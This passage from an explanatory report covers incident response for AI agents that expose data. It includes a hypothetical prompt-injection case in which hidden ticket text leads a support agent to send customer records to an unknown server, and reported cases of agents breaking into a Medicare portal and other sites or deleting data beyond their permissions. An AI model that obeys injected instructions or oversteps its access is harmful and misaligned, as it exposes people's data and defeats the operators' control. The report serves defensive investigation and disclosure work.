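PromptLocate missed about a quarter of the injected text in the Slack tasks, but removing what it found still cut the attack's success score from 0.92 to 0.05. PromptLocate took about 11 seconds per document on a modest graphics card.

The method runs only after a person or a detector has flagged a document as contaminated, so it misses undetected attacks. It also finds injected text whether or not the agent followed it. Responders can use it to choose which passages to remove, then use replay to test whether those passages caused the transfer.

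### Finding the step that went wrong

When the cause is a mistake, there may be no suspicious text to remove, so responders look for the step where the run went wrong. Researchers call this failure attribution. *HPFA* (2026) credits *Who&When* (2025) with the shift to automating it.

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the faulty step as the earliest one whose error ultimately made the system fail. Researchers use several measures of how often a method finds that step, and the figures aren't interchangeable. Step accuracy counts only answers that name the exact step. Agent accuracy requires only the right agent, so a method would score 100% on a single-agent system without locating the step. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) also reports a looser version of step accuracy that accepts answers within a fixed number of steps of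 the faulty one. In an exposure case, this version could count an answer as correct when it blames a harmless database query instead of the email that exposed the data.

One method, *DeFA* (2026), uses a language model to map how errors in a run led to later ones. For each likely cause, the model judges whether a correct alternative was available at that step and whether taking it would have led to success. In one example, an agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, a second agent compares two rankings at step 16, and the system gives the wrong count at step 19. DeFA picks step 16 as the cause, as the human annotators did.

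Responders can test whether a suspected step caused the exposure by replaying the run with a correct step in its place and letting the agent continue. However, if a prompt injection is still in the context, the agent may follow it at a later step, so correcting one step doesn't remove the cause.

Responders should treat the result of any such method as a lead. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) warns that language models used as judges can be unreliable on long runs. It adds that human labels for the faulty step are often ambiguous, so the answers used to score a method may also be open to dispute.

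The case of the insurer whose agent emailed members' diagnoses to a former supplier shows how this ambiguity arises. Suppose the agent opened an outdated contact list, chose the supplier from it, and then sent the link. A correct choice at any step would have prevented the exposure. Under the earliest-step rule, the fault lies in opening the outdated list. But checking recipients before each email may protect the insurer more, since it would also catch errors unrelated to the list.

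These methods were also built for tasks that fail, but an agent can expose data while doing its task well. In the PixelLeak cases, for example, the coding agents successfully showed reviewers that their changes worked. Responders have to define the exposure as the failure before they look for the step that caused it.

### The trigger and the conditions

Someone could object that a successful prompt injection is also a design mistake. On this view, the blame belongs with the company rather than the ticket, because the company let an agent that reads strangers' tickets query every customer's records and contact any website.

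The company's design contributed to the incident by creating the conditions that allowed the trigger to work. Responders should report those conditions, but separately from the trigger itself. In the support agent's case, the trigger was the hidden text. The conditions were the broad database access and the unrestricted web tool, both of which had been in place during the previous month's ordinary sessions.

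Ezell and colleagues provide a way to list them all. They borrow from the investigation of accidents in fields such as aviation, which treats an incident as the result of a chain of causes, and divide the causes into three types:

| Type | What it covers | In the support agent's case |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training, the developer's standing instructions, and the software around the model | The software passed hidden ticket text to the model without marking it as untrusted |
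| Contextual factors | The task, the tools, and the information available to the agent | The hidden text; a query tool that could return 1,200 customers; a web tool that could reach any site |
| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly | The agent treated the "verification step" as company procedure |

Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to classify visible errors, without assuming that an agent thinks as a person does. The types can be hard to tell apart, and the researchers advise choosing whichever one best helps to identify a fix. Public information may also be too limited for a precise answer. For EchoLeak, the researchers could say only that Copilot may have failed to recognise the hidden commands as malicious, or may have recognised them and complied anyway.

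If the company recorded only "prompt injection", it might block one ticket and leave the agent open to a reworded version. Rahman and Kim found that changing the conditions worked better than relying on the model to spot an attack. A list of permitted destinations stopped every attack, though it would also stop legitimate requests to other sites. Separating the part of the agent that read outside text from the part that held the secret also stopped the leaks, and the agent still completed 90% of its ordinary work. Training the model to resist injections with a published method left a leak rate of 32.5%.

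If the company recorded only "design mistake", it would leave out the attacker, who may now have its customers' data.

Mistakes and overreach also depend on what the agent is allowed to do. Halamish and Tokarev counted 65 incidents in which an agent deleted data or code, and in almost all of them the agent could run destructive commands without anyone confirming them. A confirmation step could have prevented many of these deletions, whether the agent had misread its task or ignored an instruction.

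An incident can also have two causes. Suppose the hidden text had been a request for the sender's own record, and the agent had failed to filter its query. The agent would then have sent data to the new address because of the manipulation, and included 1,200 customers' records because of its mistake.

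## Stating the finding and acting on it

The responders in the support agent case now have separate grades for several kinds of data and several routes. The lawyers, engineers and customers who have to act on those grades won't read the logs, so the finding needs to make sense without them.

### The parts of a finding

A usable finding has six parts:

| Part | In the support agent's case |
|---|---|
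| Data and fields | Customer records: names, email and postal addresses, order histories |
| Recipient | Whoever controls the server at the new address, still unidentified |
| Time window | 14:12 to 14:40, local time |
| Grade of certainty | Probable by web fetch, for up to 200 full records or all 1,200 email addresses |
| Cause, with its own grade | Prompt injection, probable |
| Routes that nobody could check | Name lookups from the sandbox |

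The responders grade the cause separately because it depends on different evidence. They can confirm from the logs that the agent ran the broad query and contacted the new address, so they can say what probably made it do so, even though they can't confirm that any records left.

They also have to account for the 14:10 request, which was too early to contain customer records. In the replays, the agent began by submitting the ticket, which is about 2 kB, the same size as the request, so the request probably contained the ticket. That is probably not an exposure, because whoever wrote the hidden text had already seen the ticket.

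Written out, the finding might read:

> The support agent probably sent customer data to an unidentified server between 14:12 and 14:40. Its web requests could have held up to 200 full records (names, email and postal addresses, and order histories), or the email addresses of all 1,200 customers whose records it had read. The company has ruled out email and the other websites the agent contacted as routes for the data. It can't rule out that the agent sent any or all of the 1,200 records through name lookups, which nobody logged. Hidden instructions in a support ticket probably caused the agent's actions. The company is seeking a court order for the server host's logs, which may show what the web requests contained.

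### "No evidence of exposure"

A manager may want something shorter, especially about the name lookups. Two sentences are available, and both are true:

- "We found no evidence of exposure through name lookups."
- "We found no program for sending data in the sandbox's files, its command history or the agent's submitted code, but nobody logged the lookups, so the agent could have sent customer records this way."

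Someone who reads only the first will probably assume that the responders examined the lookups. A regulator can judge from the second how far to rely on the search, and an engineer can see from it that DNS logging should be turned on. A company may reasonably give customers less technical detail than it gives a regulator, but the shorter version shouldn't imply a more thorough search than the longer one describes.

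OpenAI used the shorter form when it wrote to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, about an AI agent that had broken into one of the agency's servers. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), its security team wrote that it had "found no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials". OpenAI later said publicly that the model had retrieved credentials, among other things.

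The company may have found them on a second look or used the word differently in the two statements. Either way, the agency could not tell from that sentence which records OpenAI had searched, or how confident to be about each kind of data. With a separate grade for credentials, the agency would have known whether it needed to replace any.

### What to do about each finding

Whatever caused an exposure, responders should replace the exposed credentials, request deletion of the data and give notice. They should replace credentials first, because a stranger can use a stolen password within minutes. They should then search the account's log for anyone who used the old credential before it was replaced. The support agent's customer records contained no passwords, so the company can go straight to deletion requests and notice.

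An attacker will probably ignore a deletion request, so the company should ask the hosting provider to save the server's access logs and then take the data down.

Notice has to go to all 1,200 customers. At most 200 full records could have been exposed, but there is no way to tell from that limit which 200, and the same amount of data could have included every customer's email address. The notice should warn customers about messages that mention their real orders, because an attacker with the order histories could write convincing ones.

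If the agent was manipulated, responders save a copy of the hostile text as evidence and then remove it. They then look for every other session that read the text and check whether each one also exposed data. In the invented case, a search for the new address turns up a second ticket with the same hidden text. Another agent, which writes weekly summaries, had read that ticket the day before. It had no way to send data out, but it had copied the hidden text into its summary, where a third agent could have read it. The responders remove the text from both the ticket and the summary.

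When an agent exposes data by mistake, there may be no hostile text to remove, and the agent may well do it again on a similar task. Responders should search earlier sessions for the same mistake and narrow the agent's permissions. Replaying the task several times helps them judge how urgent this is. If the agent repeats the mistake in 3 of 20 runs and does the task 100 times a month, they can expect about 15 repeats a month, although 20 runs give only a rough estimate.

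Clearer instructions may be enough to prevent a mistake. They are less effective against overreach, because the agent has already gone past an instruction or a block. In that case, the company should remove the permission the agent used.

Narrower permissions also help when someone has manipulated the agent, because an attacker can reword a ticket and try again. The company limits the support agent's query tool to one customer at a time, restricts its web tool to a list of approved sites, and blocks name lookups from the sandbox.

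### Deadlines for notice

The legal definitions of a breach decide whether a company has to notify anyone. Once they apply, these were the main deadlines in December 2026:

| Law | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | 72 hours to tell the regulator | When the company becomes "aware" of the breach |
| US health-privacy rule | 60 calendar days at most to tell the people affected | The first day the organisation knew, or would have known with reasonable diligence |
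| Florida, New York and California | Generally 30 days to tell the people affected | Roughly, when the company discovers the breach |

Under Article 33 of the GDPR, a company has to report a breach to the regulator unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights and freedoms at risk. If it reports late, it has to explain why. It also has to tell the people affected "without undue delay" when the risk to them is likely to be high.

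The European Data Protection Board, which issues guidance on the law, considers a company aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. The company can first investigate briefly, but it must do so promptly. A supplier that ran the agent on the company's behalf must report the breach to the company without undue delay, and the board considers the company aware once it receives that report.

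Suppose the support agent's company has European customers. At 10:00 on a Monday, the company finishes its replays and raises its rating of the transfer to "probable". It then has until Thursday morning to notify the regulator. But the regulator could argue that the clock started earlier, on the day the responders found the hidden instructions, the broad query and the two large requests that followed. It is safer to count from that day and send an incomplete notice.

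The 72-hour deadline for notifying the regulator may become 96 hours, but the change was not yet law as of 24 November 2026. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that member states had agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's summary, the position would extend the deadline to 96 hours and require notice to the regulator only for breaches likely to cause a high risk. The European Parliament still had to adopt its own position before negotiations could begin, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). A company that followed the proposed rules before they became law could report a day late or fail to report a breach that it should have.

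The US health-privacy rule allows at most 60 days to give notice of a breach, and an organisation that has the facts sooner must not delay unreasonably. The 60 days can begin with an unread alert, because the rule treats a breach as discovered once staff would have known of it with reasonable diligence. The same applies to what an "agent" of the organisation knew, but here the word has its older legal meaning of a person or company acting for another.

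If a breach involves 500 or more people, the organisation has to tell HHS at the same time as the people affected. If it involves fewer than 500, the organisation can report to HHS up to 60 days after the end of the calendar year. The insurer whose agent emailed 300 members' diagnoses to a former supplier could use the later date for HHS, but would still have to tell the members within 60 days unless it rebutted the presumption of a breach.

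### Laws on AI incidents

AI-specific incident laws would add little in the support agent's case. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Clubic's interview *EDRi : « On a l’impression que la Commission écoute davantage »*. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but that duty doesn't extend to a company that uses the model to answer tickets.

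California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and also applies to the developers of the largest models. They must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, which includes losing control of a model in a way that causes death or injury. Exposing 1,200 order histories would not qualify.

Australia imposed no such duty on AI developers. Its government was considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI told a parliamentary inquiry that it would welcome this, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The government planned AI safety legislation for 2027.

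### Reporting before the cause is known

These deadlines apply even if responders have not yet established why the agent acted. A GDPR notice has to describe the nature of the breach, the approximate number of people and records where possible, the likely consequences, and what the company is doing about them. The company can supply this information in phases, and it can send the first notice without the cause if it says that the cause is not yet known.

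Before running the replays, the support agent's company could have written:

> The agent read 1,200 customer records at 14:12 and then sent about 16 kB to a server the company doesn't recognise. The company doesn't know what the agent sent or why. A ticket the agent had read contained hidden instructions, and the company is testing whether they were the cause. It will report again by Friday.

Every statement about the incident in this notice stays true whatever the replays show. If the company had called the event a prompt injection or a malfunction at this stage, it might have had to retract the claim. Calling it a malfunction might also have led customers to think that no attacker had their data.

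Each later notice should give its date and list what has changed since the last one. Otherwise, a customer who sees "200 records" in one notice and "1,200 email addresses" in another can't tell whether the second number is a correction or a count of a different kind of data.

The company can also act before it knows the cause. Limiting the agent to one customer per query takes little work and would reduce the damage from any of the three causes. Removing one ticket's hidden text would help only if that text caused the exposure.

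### The Medicare portal

OpenAI held back its notice to Services Australia for about a month after recording the incident. The Australian government released nearly 100 pages of correspondence on 23 November 2026, from which Information Age reconstructed the events:

| Date in 2026, Australian Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, around 04:00 to 05:00 | An agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending breaks into the Medicare statistics portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
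| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident, after a review covering billions of agent runs |
| 10 September, 02:42 | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia provides for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 14:12 | The agency's cybersecurity staff find the email in their daily check |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability |

OpenAI took 54 days to find the incident and at least another 29 to report it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) dates the intrusion to 18 June, which is the correct date in California, so a finding that involves more than one country needs to state the time zone of its dates.

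Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the Australian inquiry on 6 October that the company had waited because it "wanted to understand more of the facts". But Services Australia had some of those facts. Its server might have recorded which files the agent opened, and OpenAI could learn that only by asking the agency.

The agency may also have been about to lose those records. If it kept server logs for 60 days, for example, the entries for 19 June would have expired on 18 August, six days after OpenAI recorded the incident and about three weeks before it sent the email. A notice on 12 August giving only the server, the hour of the intrusion and a request to preserve the logs would have been more useful than a fuller one in September. It would also have let the agency start work on the vulnerability sooner, leaving less time for anyone else to find and use it.

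The address the email was sent to caused further delay. The email went unread for about 35 hours, roughly half the time the GDPR allows for notifying a regulator. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials learned of the incident only nine days after the email arrived. The agency was partly responsible for that delay, since its staff had seen the email on the second day. Still, a sender can phone a named security officer and ask them to confirm receipt, and should try another contact if they don't.

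Even a data protection law as strict as the GDPR might not have required an earlier notice. OpenAI says its model obtained no individual patient records, and statistics about groups of patients are normally not personal data. This is a good argument for a separate duty to report intrusions by AI agents. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the intrusion without OpenAI's email.

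OpenAI has since changed its practice. Kwon told the inquiry that it is "better to inform even with partial information", and The Straits Times reports that the company now promises immediate notice and regular updates. OpenAI gave notice faster in a later case. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), citing the *Guardian*, reports that on 29 September OpenAI discovered that its agents had accessed non-public bushfire data on a New South Wales government website. OpenAI told the state government and the Australian Signals Directorate after a 48-hour review. The access dated from June, so most of the delay came before anyone at OpenAI knew about it.

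Some early notices will turn out to describe nothing serious, and an agency that receives many of them may start to ignore them. A sender can reduce that risk by stating how strong the evidence is for each claim and asking for one specific action, such as preserving an hour of logs.

### OpenAI's wider review

OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion during a review it began after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It is using AI models to read about 50 petabytes of data. Information Age reports that this takes about 7,000 dedicated graphics processors and costs more than US$500,000 a day. The review has gone back to November 2025, so it would miss any earlier incident.

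The published figures count different things:

| Figure | Date in 2026 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly two dozen | Mid-September | Incidents of undesirable agent behaviour, by one insider's estimate |
| More than 100 | 26 September | Organisations that OpenAI had notified |
| More than 80 | 16 November | Times OpenAI lost control of agents during testing, according to California |

The first figure comes from a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The second comes from Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*, and no higher count of notified organisations had appeared by the start of December. The third comes from the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which attributes it to an admission by OpenAI.

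None of these figures is a count of exposures. Constantin reports that OpenAI told the organisations a notice does not automatically mean a significant security incident. One incident can also affect several organisations. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the 80 are cases OpenAI itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. To count exposures, an outsider would need the data, recipient and grade for each case.

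The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI has refused to provide that kind of detail, answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has engaged constructively with the state, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). No court had ruled on the allegations when California filed the suit.

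The scope of the review is also in dispute. Reuters reported that OpenAI's lawyers had discouraged investigators on the Hugging Face case from looking into other incidents, which OpenAI denies. An organisation that has received no notice should therefore not assume it was unaffected. OpenAI's models may have missed its case, or the reviewers may not have reached it yet, since the company is working on the most severe cases first.

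OpenAI could notify organisations because its records contained their website addresses. It had no similar information about the owners of the 53 leaked ChatGPT images, because it had removed the account details before training. PetaPixel reports that OpenAI also cited its privacy policy as a reason it could not trace the owners.

The GDPR allows public notice when contacting each person would take disproportionate effort, if the notice informs people as effectively. OpenAI announced to users that such images existed but hasn't given dates or descriptions, so a user who had left the training setting on can't tell whether any of the 53 images were theirs.
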